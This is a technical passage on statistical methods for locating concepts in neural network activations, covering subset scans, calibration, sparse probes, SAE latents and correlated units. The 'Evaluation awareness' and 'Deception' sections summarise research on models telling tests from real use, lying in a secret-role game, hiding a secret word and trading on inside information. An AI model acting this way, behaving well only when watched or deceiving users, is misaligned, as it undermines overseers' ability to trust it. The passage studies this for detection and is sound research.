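A layer of 4,096 neurons has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ subsets, but each of these steps only needs to check 4,096 of them for each α. This follows from the linear-time subset scanning property, which Cintas and colleagues credit to Daniel Neill (2012). We rank the neurons by the share of their p-values below α. Every neuron has the same number of p-values, so the best set of k neurons is the one with the most p-values below α, which is the top k in the ranking. We therefore only need to score the top one, the top two, and so on.

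For example, suppose the scan has selected three inputs, and four neurons have 3, 3, 1 and 0 p-values below 0.05.

| Neurons kept | p-values below 0.05 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 3 of 3 | 9.0 |
| Top two | 6 of 6 | 18.0 |
| Top three | 7 of 9 | 16.3 |
| All four | 7 of 12 | 13.1 |

The scan keeps the top two neurons, then sorts the inputs in the same way. Each step finds the best answer for its half of the problem, but alternating between them can still get stuck at a combination that neither step can improve, so the search is worth repeating from several random starting points.

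Searching a group of inputs together lets weak evidence from each one add up. Cintas and colleagues compared ordinary computer-generated images of handwritten digits with generated images that people had rated as creative. Scanning one image at a time gave an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. Scanning groups gave 0.97 for telling groups that were 10% creative from groups with none. The second task is easier because it only requires detecting that a group contains creative images, without identifying them. The process that generated the creative images also switches on normally quiet neurons, so unusual activations were to be expected.

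### Calibrating the scan

A high score means little unless we compare it with the scores the search produces on ordinary data. If nothing unusual happens in the layer of 100 neurons, about five will still have p-values below 0.05. Those five score 5 × log(20), or about 15.0. If we had picked these five in advance, the probability that all their p-values would be below 0.05 would be about one in 3.2 million. But the scan picks them because their p-values are below 0.05, and it can find a set like this in almost any input.

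The remedy is to run the entire search, including every threshold and restart, on fresh background inputs and record how high the scores get. If the neurons are independent and α is fixed at 0.05, ten or more neurons fall below the threshold on about 3% of background inputs, so a score of 30.0 or higher is significant at the 0.05 level. A score of 44.9 requires 15 neurons below the threshold, which happens on about one background input in 7,400.

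Comparing the final score with background scores limits false alarms, but the scan can still return the wrong set. Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, studied this problem in networks such as maps of neighbouring counties, where the scan looks for a connected group of nodes. In simulations with no real pattern, the highest expected scores ranged from 132 in a graph of 1,000 nodes to 2,677 in one of about 21,000. A real pattern has to score higher than this to stand out, so subtle patterns are hard to detect. The search also favours high thresholds and large sets, because these include more chance results.

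Their solution is to change what the score counts as expected. In place of α, they use

α′(N, α) = the average, under the null hypothesis, of the highest share of p-values below α in any allowed set of size N.

They estimate α′ by replacing all the p-values with random numbers between 0 and 1, repeating the search, and averaging over 200 replicas. The calibrated Berk-Jones score is N × KL(N_α/N, α′).

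We can apply this to the 100 neurons, allowing any subset because neurons have no map to limit which ones can be grouped. By chance, the best set of 15 would contain about five p-values below 0.05, so α′ is about 5/15, or 1/3, instead of 0.05. Suppose ten of the 15 neurons respond to the input and the other five are included by chance. Raising α to 0.20 would add about 13 more neurons by chance, for a total of 28.

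| Set | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 neurons, with 15 below 0.05 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| The 15 neurons below 0.05 | 44.9 | 16.5 |
| The 28 neurons below 0.20 | 45.1 | 9.5 |
| Five neurons below 0.05, nothing unusual happening | 15.0 | 0.9 |

The set of 28 gets a slightly higher original score than the set of 15, although most of its neurons are irrelevant. Calibration puts the set of 15 clearly ahead and reduces the score of the chance result to almost nothing.

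Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding patterns, each covering about 1% of the nodes, in five real networks. The calibrated scan had an average F1 score of 0.60 at recovering these nodes, compared with 0.45 for the best of six existing methods. Without calibration, the same search did worse than five of the six, so the improvement came from the calibration. The plain sorted scan, which is the closest to what researchers use on neurons, came last, but it was at a disadvantage in this test because it ignores the connections between nodes.

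Replicas made of independent random numbers ignore correlations between neurons (discussed in a later section). Real background inputs preserve these correlations, which is a reason to use them instead when calibrating scores for neural networks. Neither of the two language model studies below reports calibrating its scores with either method.

### False statements in BERT and OPT

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of the scan on language models. The "hallucinations" were false statements from an existing dataset, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya," rather than errors that a model had generated. The researchers scanned layers 10 and 12 of BERT base, and layers 20 and 24 of OPT 6.7B, a Meta model from 2022 with 4,096 neurons per layer. The background was 1,500 true statements about cities. Each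 of the ten test sets had 800 statements, 80 of them false.

Some neurons were more active on false statements and others less active, so they tried two ways of covering both. The first combined the results of a scan for high activations and a scan for low ones. The second ran three two-tailed scans in a row, removing the statements each scan flagged before starting the next. For comparison, they trained a small neural network to classify 3,427 labelled statements on other topics. The table gives precision (the share of flagged statements that were false) and then recall (the share of false statements flagged).

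| Model and layer | Trained classifier | High and low scans | Three two-tailed scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.10, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.61 | 0.11, 0.63 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.13, 0.43 | 0.07, 0.47 | 0.09, 0.39 |
| OPT, layer 20 | 0.33, 0.74 | 0.45, 0.61 | 0.16, 0.73 |
| OPT, layer 24 | 0.27, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.42 | 0.15, 0.69 |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 0.10, so no method worked well on BERT. On OPT, the combined high and low scans did about as well as the classifier, even though they used no labelled falsehoods. The 0.69 is uncertain, because its standard deviation across the ten test sets was 0.27 and the appendix gives a precision of only 0.19 for what appears to be the same setting.

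The size of the neuron set depended heavily on how many statements were false. In layer 24 of OPT, when 20% or 50% of the statements were false, a single two-tailed scan selected about 300 neurons (7%). It flagged no true statements, but it found only about a quarter of the false ones. At 50%, separate scans for high and low activations each found a quarter of the false statements too. These must have been almost the same statements, because combining the two scans added almost none, but the two sets of neurons did not overlap. The scans may have found one distinctive kind of false statement instead of a general signal of falsehood.

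When only 10% of the statements were false, the first two-tailed scan selected 15% of the neurons on average, and three scans together selected 75%. For toxic text, a single scan selected about 65% of the neurons regardless of how much of the text was toxic. This could mean that toxicity is spread across more neurons than falsehood, or that its signal was weaker and the uncalibrated scan selected many neurons by chance.

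### Personas in Llama 3

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, used the scan to compare the neurons that respond to different viewpoints. They studied 14 "personas": five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political views. For each persona, a language model wrote and labelled 300 statements that matched it and 300 that did not.

To choose a layer, they reduced the activations to their principal components and measured how far apart the two groups of statements were. They did this for instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each. The groups were farthest apart in the last third of the layers. Llama's final layer gave the clearest separation overall, so they scanned only its 4,096 activations, read at the last token of each statement. They used the non-matching statements as the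 background. Across the 14 personas, precision ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 and recall from 0.76 to 1.00.

They then compared the neuron sets within each topic.

| Topic | Personas | Neurons in every persona's set | Neurons unique to each persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 5 | 719 | 15 to 57 |
| Politics | 4 | 386 | 84 to 227 |
| Personality | 5 | 312 | 62 to 209 |

Cintas and colleagues conclude that the model represents political views in more distinct places, while ethical theories share many neurons. The second conclusion is better supported. Politics has only four personas, and each persona's set of neurons will have more unique members when there are fewer other sets to overlap with. If every set were a random half of the layer, each persona would have about 256 unique neurons with four personas and about 128 with five. This could explain the small difference between politics and personality.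 Ethics and personality both have five personas, so the much greater overlap in ethics needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the ethics sets were larger, but the reported sizes are inconsistent and don't show whether this is true. For agreeableness in the final layer, one table gives 1,167 neurons and another gives 2,210, with identical precision and recall.

The set sizes also show the pattern that Wang and colleagues warned about. For three personality traits, the scan selected between 2,815 and 3,240 neurons in layer 1, where its precision was only 0.39 to 0.60. In the final layer, where precision was nearly perfect, it selected about 1,200, according to the same table. The sets were largest where precision was lowest, so a large set is not good evidence that a concept is diffuse.

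The scan did better than three other detectors on the personality traits, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Two of the detectors, local outlier factor and isolation forest, look for unusual individual examples. They flagged almost everything, with a precision of about 0.5. The third, k-means, divides the examples into two clusters. For three of the five traits, its precision and recall averaged about 0.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.37, which is what five nearly perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. K-means does not indicate which cluster is which, so the failed run may have separated the statements perfectly but with the labels swapped. On those three traits, k-means may have been as good as the scan.

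Telling a persona from others in the same topic was much harder. When the background consisted of statements matching the other personas, precision was between 0.42 and 0.63 for nine of the 14 personas. The neurons that distinguish liberal statements from non-liberal ones may therefore respond to something broader than liberalism. In the conference version, Cintas and colleagues add that their findings are correlations, and that researchers would need to edit the activations to show whether these neurons cause the model to express a persona.

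### A clean background instead of labels

Scanning is useful mainly because it can find a pattern nobody has described in advance. It needs only ordinary examples, which are usually much easier to collect than examples of deception or toxic text.

The ordinary examples still have to be free of the concept being searched for. Rateike and colleagues needed 1,500 statements known to be true, and they acknowledge that assuming a background without falsehoods is unrealistic in many settings. The persona study used labels to build its background, so it did not really test the method's main advantage.

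The scan also responds to any difference between the new inputs and the background. If the new sentences are longer, it may return neurons that track length. A probe's labels specify which difference matters, though they can also correlate with something else, such as length. Rateike and colleagues had to check the labels afterwards to tell that their scan had found false statements.

The pattern must also be common enough in the batch for the scan to detect it. For stereotyped sentences in layer 24 of OPT, the combined high and low scans had a precision of 0.10 when 10% of the sentences were stereotyped, no better than chance. At 50%, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.93. A trained classifier labels each sentence separately, so its recall does not depend on what else is in the batch. An auditor who can write the test sentences can make the pattern common, but someone monitoring a deployed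 model can't control how often it appears.

### What the p-values leave out

Converting activations to p-values makes the scan robust, but it discards information. With α fixed at 0.05, for example, a p-value of 0.001 counts the same as one of 0.049. The scan also ignores how neurons vary together. In the earlier example of two correlated neurons, the second neuron's p-values look like background, so the scan would select it only by chance, even though it improves the Fisher direction. The scan cannot detect the exclusive-or concept either.

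Diffuse concepts are a more common difficulty. Suppose we scan 100 inputs that all contain the concept in the previous section's example, which had 100 weak neurons among 1,000. Each of the 100 neurons will have p-values below 0.05 on about 6.8% of the inputs instead of 5%. If the scan keeps all the inputs and uses α = 0.05, its best set will score about 230. The same search on background inputs would score about 190, with a standard deviation of about 14, so after calibration the scan would usually detect the concept.

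However, the scan would not find the right neurons. Its highest-scoring set would contain about 260 neurons, including only about 50 of the 100 that carry the concept. Calibrating the score for set size cannot fix this, because many irrelevant neurons have more small p-values than many of the neurons that carry the concept. A scan can identify the members of a group when each one responds clearly on many of the inputs, but when the responses are this weak, most of the neurons it returns are irrelevant, even if the set's score is significant.

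## How many features real concepts occupy

Whether a single-unit search, a scan or a joint test works best depends on how many units carry the concept. That number has to be measured in real networks, and the result depends partly on how researchers count.

### Accuracy as the number of units grows

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k units. The researcher picks k units, fits a probe to them, scores it on held-out examples, and repeats this for larger k. If accuracy is high at k = 1 and barely rises as k grows, one unit is enough to detect the concept.

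The table below gives AUROCs for four invented layers of 1,000 units. In each layer, an ideal probe on all the units has an effect size of 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. The noise is independent across units, except in the 100 copies, which are identical.

| Units that carry the concept | Best 1 | Best 10 | Best 100 | All except the best 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
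| Ten, equally strong | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| All 1,000, equally weak | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 100 copies of one unit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A k-sparse probe measures how few units are enough to detect a concept, which can be far fewer than the number that carry it. For example, the probe gets the same score at every k whether one unit carries the concept or 100 identical copies of that unit do.

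Accuracy can also level off because there is too little training data. With 50 training examples per group, a difference-of-means probe on all 1,000 weak units has an AUROC of about 0.67 instead of 0.92. Adding units then seems to help little, even though every unit carries the concept.

A layer of 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten, too many to test, so most studies choose units by scoring each one separately and taking the top k. This method misses units that help only in combination with others. In the earlier example of two correlated neurons, the second neuron has no difference in means, so a ranking would put it last, but adding it raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

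### Deleting the best units and refitting

In delete-and-refit, the researcher instead removes the best k units, fits a new probe to the rest, and checks how much accuracy remains, much as Haxby and colleagues did with voxels. In the table, removing ten units leaves no trace of a concept that occupies one unit, but has no effect on a concept with 100 copies.

Some researchers delete directions instead of units. Iterative null-space projection fits a linear probe, removes the component of the activations along the probe's direction, and repeats this on what is left. Even if the later probes still work, the concept isn't necessarily distributed.

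In the example of two correlated neurons, the groups differ only in neuron 1, yet a second probe still detects the concept after we remove the Fisher direction, (1, −0.8). The only direction left is (0.8, 1), along which the concept has an effect size of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.63. Removing neuron 1 instead would leave an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio measures how evenly a direction spreads its weight over the units:

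PR = (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)² / (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + wₚ⁴).

The participation ratio, (Σw²)²/Σw⁴, is 1 if one unit has all the weight and p if all p units have equal weight. For the weights (3, 1, 1, 1), it is 12²/84, or about 1.7, so this direction is closer to using one unit than four. If the units have different scales, each weight should first be multiplied by its unit's standard deviation. Otherwise a unit with tiny activations may look important only because its weight is large to compensate.

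Sampling error can greatly inflate the participation ratio. Suppose again that one neuron out of 1,000 carries the whole concept, with an effect size of 1. The true direction has a ratio of 1. A difference-of-means direction learned from 50 examples per group has a ratio of about 280, because the random weights on the other 999 neurons are together larger than the real weight. Pure noise would give about 333. With 5,000 examples per group, the ratio falls to about 2.

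The same activations can also give a high or low ratio depending on the fitting method. When several units carry the same information, a penalty on squared weights spreads the weight among them, while a penalty on absolute weights (an L1 penalty) tends to concentrate it on one.

### Why a significant joint test is not enough

The joint null hypothesis is false if even one unit differs between the classes, so rejecting it does not show that a concept is spread across many units. The sum of squares cannot distinguish a diffuse concept from one confined to a single unit, because its distribution depends only on the total squared effect. A hundred independent units with effect sizes of 0.15 have a total squared effect of 100 × 0.15², or 2.25, the same as one unit with an effect size of 1.5. With 1,000 units and 100 examples per class, the test detects either concept about 78% of the time.

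We can tell a concentrated concept from a diffuse one by removing the strongest unit, which we find using other examples. The test's power then falls to 5% for the concentrated concept and stays at about 77% for the diffuse one.

### Neurons in the Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large survey of language models with k-sparse probes. They tested activations inside the feed-forward blocks of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, such as programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations.

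They also improved on simple rankings. One of their methods starts with many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits the probe, and repeats this until k neurons remain. Another finds the provably best set of k neurons when k is small. But both methods first discard neurons with small differences in means, so the second method's set is provably best only among the neurons left after that step.

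In early layers, the models represented many features, such as the phrase "social security", as combinations of a few polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single broad feature, such as whether the text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues say "seemingly" because showing that a neuron responds to nothing else would require testing it on every kind of text.

Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average. As the models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

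The survey also showed that the count depends on the labels. If the negative examples for "politician" are all names of other people, a probe may pick a neuron that responds to any political content. If the negative examples are random words, it may pick one that responds to any person. Precision and recall can help identify such mismatches. A neuron with high precision but low recall may represent something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text.

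### SAE latents on 113 tasks

If an SAE gave each concept its own latent, a probe on a few latents would do as well as a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they took the k latents whose average activation differed most between yes and no examples and fitted a logistic regression to them.

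The average AUROC rose with k, the number of latents in the probe, so the study used 16 latents for probes that were easy to interpret and 128 for the best performance. The total number of latents in the SAE mattered much less.

They tested whether the latents added anything to ordinary methods by choosing the best of five baselines for each task on validation data, then choosing again with SAE probes among the options. The baselines used raw activations and ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score on test data. SAE probes also didn't improve the average score when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

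These results don't show that the concepts are diffuse. An SAE loses some information when it encodes the activations, so a probe on 128 latents could fall short even if those latents contained everything the SAE kept about a concept. We would need the score of a probe on all the latents to tell whether the shortfall comes from this loss or from concepts being spread across more than 128 latents.

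Kantamneni and colleagues came closer to counting latents in a smaller experiment on three tasks. They took the top eight latents, had a language model rank them by relevance, and tested smaller sets on altered data. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. The other seven latents apparently picked up patterns that did not carry over to the altered data.

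On the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the change was 0.077. The paper calls this an increase, but it was presumably a decrease, because the paper also concludes that the task needs all eight latents.

These 113 tasks are now part of the SAEBench suite as sae-probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared them with the suite's older five-dataset test, running each test five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents and changing only the random seed. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 0.05 level.

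| Test | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, 5 datasets | 0.722 (0.035) | 0.852 (0.012) |
| sae-probes, 113 datasets | 0.763 (0.004) | 0.800 (0.008) |

Using five latents instead of one adds 0.130 on the older test, which has five datasets, and 0.037 on the newer one, which has 113. Both gains are much larger than the random variation between runs, so the best single latent misses some relevant information on average. But the gain is 3.5 times as large on the older test, so the choice of tasks, and perhaps of fitting method, strongly affects how spread out concepts appear. The averages also don't show whether most concepts need a few latents or a few concepts need many.

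The scores are less useful for choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and a different variant scored highest on the older test at k = 1 each time. The test's rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. This may mean that the SAE that best captures concepts in one latent is not the best for probes that use ten, but with so few SAEs, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

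Human concepts may also be combinations of the model's own features. In Chanin's example, if a model represents capital and lower-case L separately, detecting "is the letter L" takes two latents, even if each of the model's features is perfectly concentrated in one latent.

### Helices, strands and amino acids

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares single latents with the whole set in a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The model's trunk processes the amino acid sequence, and its diffusion module then generates the atom positions. Proteins suit this comparison because software can label every amino acid in a known structure as part of a helix, a strand or neither.

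They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents and scored four ways of reading each concept: the best neuron, the best latent, a probe on all the latents, and a probe on the raw activations. The scores are F1, measured at or near the end of the trunk.

| Concept | Best single latent | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Strand | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Type of amino acid | 0.86 | 0.996 |

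In the trunk, the probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1. The SAE had therefore kept nearly all the information about helices and strands, but the best latent held only part of it. In the diffusion module, the same probe recovered about 82%, so information lost by the SAE explains more of the gap there.

The comparison was biased toward single latents, because Jedryszek and colleagues chose and scored the best latent on the same proteins but scored the probes on held-out ones. The true gaps are probably slightly larger. However, 256 of the 2,048 latents are active at a time, a much larger share than in most SAEs, and a sparser SAE might have a cleaner latent for helices.

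The scores also don't cover any number of latents between one and 2,048. Matching the raw probe for strands might take five latents or five hundred, and a search for individual latents would be suitable only in the first case.

Incomplete labels can make every unit look worse than it is. When Jedryszek and colleagues used a database that labels only regions studied in experiments, the raw probe's best F1 for helices was 0.41 instead of 0.85. About 90% of its apparent false alarms were helices that the database had not labelled.

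They also ran a version of delete-and-refit, shifting each protein's activations so that helices, strands and other regions had the same average. New linear probes then had an AUROC of 0.5, as they must when the averages are equal. But probes that could use products of activations still scored 0.65 to 0.75, down from 0.90 to 0.96. Some nonlinear information may therefore remain after a deletion even when a linear probe scores at chance.

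### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. It matters for safety because a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584.

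Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for similar directions in about 35 open models. They compared the direction in one small model, Gemma 3 1B, with the directions of an SAE's latents, and the closest had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.198. They describe the model's direction as "predictive but diffuse".

If the latents' directions were perpendicular, a maximum cosine of 0.198 would imply a participation ratio of at least 1/0.198², or about 25. The directions in an SAE overlap, so this is only a rough guide. A cosine of 0.198 is still higher than chance would explain, since the closest of 16,000 random directions in the model's 1,152 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.12.

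The low cosines have at least two other possible explanations. One is that the direction is a poor estimate. In the example with one informative neuron out of 1,000, the direction learned from 50 examples per group has a cosine of only 0.16 with that neuron. The probe for Gemma 3 1B was fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the study's best probe, which was on Llama 3.2 1B.

The other explanation is that the direction mixes several cues about format. Latent 547 was more active on test prompts overall. But it averaged 1.0 to 2.7 on three sets of benchmark-style prompts and 13.8 to 46.6 on three casual sets, whether or not the prompts were tests. Latent 15800 was more specific, averaging 12.3 on benchmark-style test prompts and less than 2 on the other five sets. It seems to respond to words meaning "statement". A direction that combined several such cues would not closely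 resemble any one of them.

A latent with a low cosine may still be a good detector. In the earlier study of conflicting instructions, the Fisher and difference-of-means directions were almost perpendicular, yet both predicted the model's choice better than chance. Nayan and colleagues call their SAE analysis exploratory. Fitting k-sparse probes to the same latents would test more directly how many of them carry the distinction.

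### Deception

Research has found some evidence that deception is spread across many features and some that it is concentrated in a few. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in a game where a player with a secret role can win by lying about it. Every model lied at least once.

SAE latents with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Adjusting more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it lying, although adjusting a latent for bananas did stop it mentioning bananas.

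In a separate experiment, a Llama 70B model received 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. This time the analysis ignored the labels and reduced the whole pattern of SAE activations to a two-dimensional map. Responses in which the model made the trade formed separate clusters from those in which it refused.

The two experiments used different tasks as well as different methods, so the trading experiment doesn't show what went wrong in the game, although the contrast would fit a concept that many latents share and no single latent captures. Clusters on a map are also weaker evidence than accuracy on held-out examples. Some of the latents that differed most between the two groups concerned securities regulation and financial transactions, so the map may separate responses by whether they discussed making a trade rather than by whether they were deceptive.

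The labels may also be wrong, since a latent could track lying perfectly under a misleading label. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that either bad labels or a distributed concept would explain their results. Ranking every latent by how well it separated lies from honest answers in the game would help distinguish these explanations.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) found a much more concentrated pattern in Qwen3-4B. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how latents in one layer influence those in the next. Lim and colleagues gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the word.

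A manual search started from words in the prompt such as "hidden", followed the connections between latents, and kept any latent that could reverse the model's answer. It found 112 latents, ten of which each appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts. Two of those ten, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had far more outgoing connections than the others.

Pushing these two latents down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Pushing down pairs of the other eight latents did this 45.8% of the time, averaged over all 28 possible pairs. Pushing the two latents up had a weaker effect. It made the model hide the word in 17.3% of the cases where it had revealed it, compared with an average of 3.7% for the other pairs. Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but ranking one pair against 28 others cannot give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.034.

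The intervention was also extreme, because it pushed a latent down by replacing its activation x with x − 5x, or −4x, instead of zero. The result shows that two latents can control the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on them alone. The other pairs succeeded almost half the time, so other latents can influence the same behaviour.

The search kept a latent only if changing that latent reversed the answer, so it would have missed a concept made up of hundreds of weak latents. Keeping a secret on request is also a different behaviour from lying to win a game. In both studies, the latents that responded most reliably were about secrecy, and neither study identified a latent for lying in general.

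In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) applied iterative null-space projection to Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. On the dataset where logistic regression worked best, its AUROC was 0.84 and the projection method's was 0.82. On the other three datasets, both methods scored between 0.13 and 0.64, so there was no consistent signal to localise. They interpret the results as evidence of a "partly distributed" representation. However, as the two-neuron example showed, a signal that survives the removal of a fitted direction can still come from one neuron.

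They also compared raw activations with SAE latents in Gemma 2 27B, and logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.67 on the same dataset with either one. Together, the latents seem to retain the signal, but the probe used all 131,072 of them, so it doesn't show how many are needed.

Refusal also appears to involve more than one direction, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026).

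### Concentrated, moderately spread and diffuse cases

The table sorts the clearest cases by how many units the concept seems to occupy.

| Pattern | Concept | Units | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | The amino acid cysteine | SAE latents in Boltz-1 | One latent has an F1 of 0.90 at the end of the trunk and about 0.99 in the middle |
| Concentrated | Python code | Middle-layer neurons in Pythia | Single neurons seem dedicated to it |
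| Concentrated | Keeping a secret on request | Transcoder latents in Qwen3-4B | Two latents can control the answer |
| Moderately spread | "Social security" | Early-layer neurons in Pythia | The model combines several polysemantic neurons |
| Moderately spread | Subject-verb agreement | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons reproduce the behaviour |
| Moderately spread | Helices | SAE latents in Boltz-1 | One latent has an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for a raw probe |
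| Possibly diffuse | Strands | SAE latents in Boltz-1 | One latent has an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a raw probe |
| Possibly diffuse | Evaluation awareness | SAE latents in Gemma 3 1B | No latent has a cosine above 0.20 with the probe |

The evidence is weakest for diffuse concepts. If even the best single latent detects a concept poorly, the concept may need hundreds of latents or only five. Confirming that a concept is diffuse would require showing that a k-sparse probe keeps improving as k rises into the hundreds, and that the concept can still be detected after its best units are deleted. The table omits general deception because the studies used the word "deception" for different behaviours, and their results don't show how many units any of those behaviours occupies.

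Whether a concept looks concentrated or spread out can depend on the choice of units. For the type of amino acid, the best neuron in Boltz-1 has an F1 of about 0.36 and the best SAE latent 0.86, so the concept looks spread out in the neurons and fairly concentrated in the SAE. The reverse happens with "starts with S", which is a single direction in the raw activations, but absorption divides it among several latents. In a residual stream, a rotation can concentrate or spread any single direction, so researchers learn little about a concept by counting its coordinates unless they have an independent reason to prefer those axes.

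## When neurons and examples are not independent

Most of the calculations so far assumed that noise is independent across neurons and that each labelled example is a separate piece of evidence. Real data often violate both assumptions. Neurons in a layer share inputs, so many of their activations rise and fall together, and a dataset may contain hundreds of tokens from one document or dozens of answers to one question.

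Correlations between neurons change the values a test statistic takes by chance, and shuffling the labels corrects for this. But an ordinary shuffle does not correct for correlated examples, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

### What a correlation of 0.01 does to a joint test

The z-scores of two units have the same correlation as the units' activations do within each class. If every pair of p units has a correlation of ρ, the summed z-score has a variance of

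1 + (p − 1)ρ

instead of 1. With 1,000 units and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is 10.99 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. The usual cutoff of 1.645 then gives false alarms 31% of the time instead of 5%. Nobody would notice such a correlation by looking at pairs of units, because with 200 examples the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.07.

For the purposes of this test, the 1,000 units are worth

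p / (1 + (p − 1)ρ),

or about 91, independent ones. Adding more units helps very little, since this effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

To bring false alarms back to 5%, the cutoff must rise from 1.645 to 5.45. The test's power to detect the hundred weak units in the earlier example then falls from 96% to about 26%.

Other joint tests are less sensitive to dependence. The table gives their false alarm rates for 1,000 units with cutoffs that assume the units are independent.

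| Correlation between units | Summed z-scores | Sum of squares | One-sided Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 20% | 5% |

The sum of squares depends on the squared correlation, so its effective number of units is p / (1 + (p − 1)ρ²), which is still about 909 when the correlation is 0.01. With a corrected cutoff, the sum of squares detects the hundred weak units about 71% of the time, compared with 78% when the units are independent. The earlier advice to use sums for weak effects in the same direction therefore holds only when the average correlation between units is very close to zero.

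### Keeping each activation vector whole

The simplest way to get the right cutoff is to shuffle the labels and leave each example's full list of activations intact. Every shuffled dataset then has the same correlations between units as the real one. In the example above, the summed z-scores from the shuffles would have a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the cutoff would be correct without an estimate of ρ.

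Shuffling each unit's activations separately would destroy those correlations and bring back the 31% false alarm rate. Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, measured a similar error. They tested whether a small network's output depended on one of its eight inputs by shuffling that input alone, retraining the network, and comparing the output's sensitivity to the input before and after. For an input with no effect, the test gave false alarms 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 9% when the average size of their correlations was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60. An irrelevant input can pick up some influence from the relevant inputs it correlates with, and shuffling it alone removes that influence, which can produce a false alarm.

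Shuffling whole vectors also improves single-unit testing. In the max-T method, a researcher records the largest score across units in each shuffle, then calls a unit significant if its real score exceeds 95% of those maxima. *The Cluster Depth Tests* (Frossard and Renaud, 2021) explains why this matters for brain recordings, where 600 time points and 128 channels can mean 76,800 highly correlated tests. A Bonferroni correction ignores this correlation and loses a great deal of power.

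Suppose 1,000 units consist of ten independent groups of 100 identical copies. One-sided Bonferroni uses a cutoff of 3.89, but only ten of the tests are distinct, so the max-T cutoff would be about 2.57. For an effect size of 0.4 with 100 examples per class, the lower cutoff raises power from about 14% to 60%. SAE latents fire at very different rates, so their scores are not directly comparable. The related min-p method handles this by recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest score.

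Label shuffling assumes that the examples would be interchangeable if the concept made no difference. This assumption can fail even when the two groups have equal averages. If 20 positive examples have twice the standard deviation of 180 negative ones, a shuffle test on the raw difference in means gives false alarms about 25% of the time. Using groups of equal size, or dividing the difference by a standard error that allows for unequal variances, largely fixes the problem.

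### Cancelling shared noise

Shuffling corrects the false alarms but does not recover the lost power. Hotelling's test and the Fisher direction can sometimes recover it by using the covariance matrix to identify and cancel noise that the units share, as in the earlier example of two correlated neurons.

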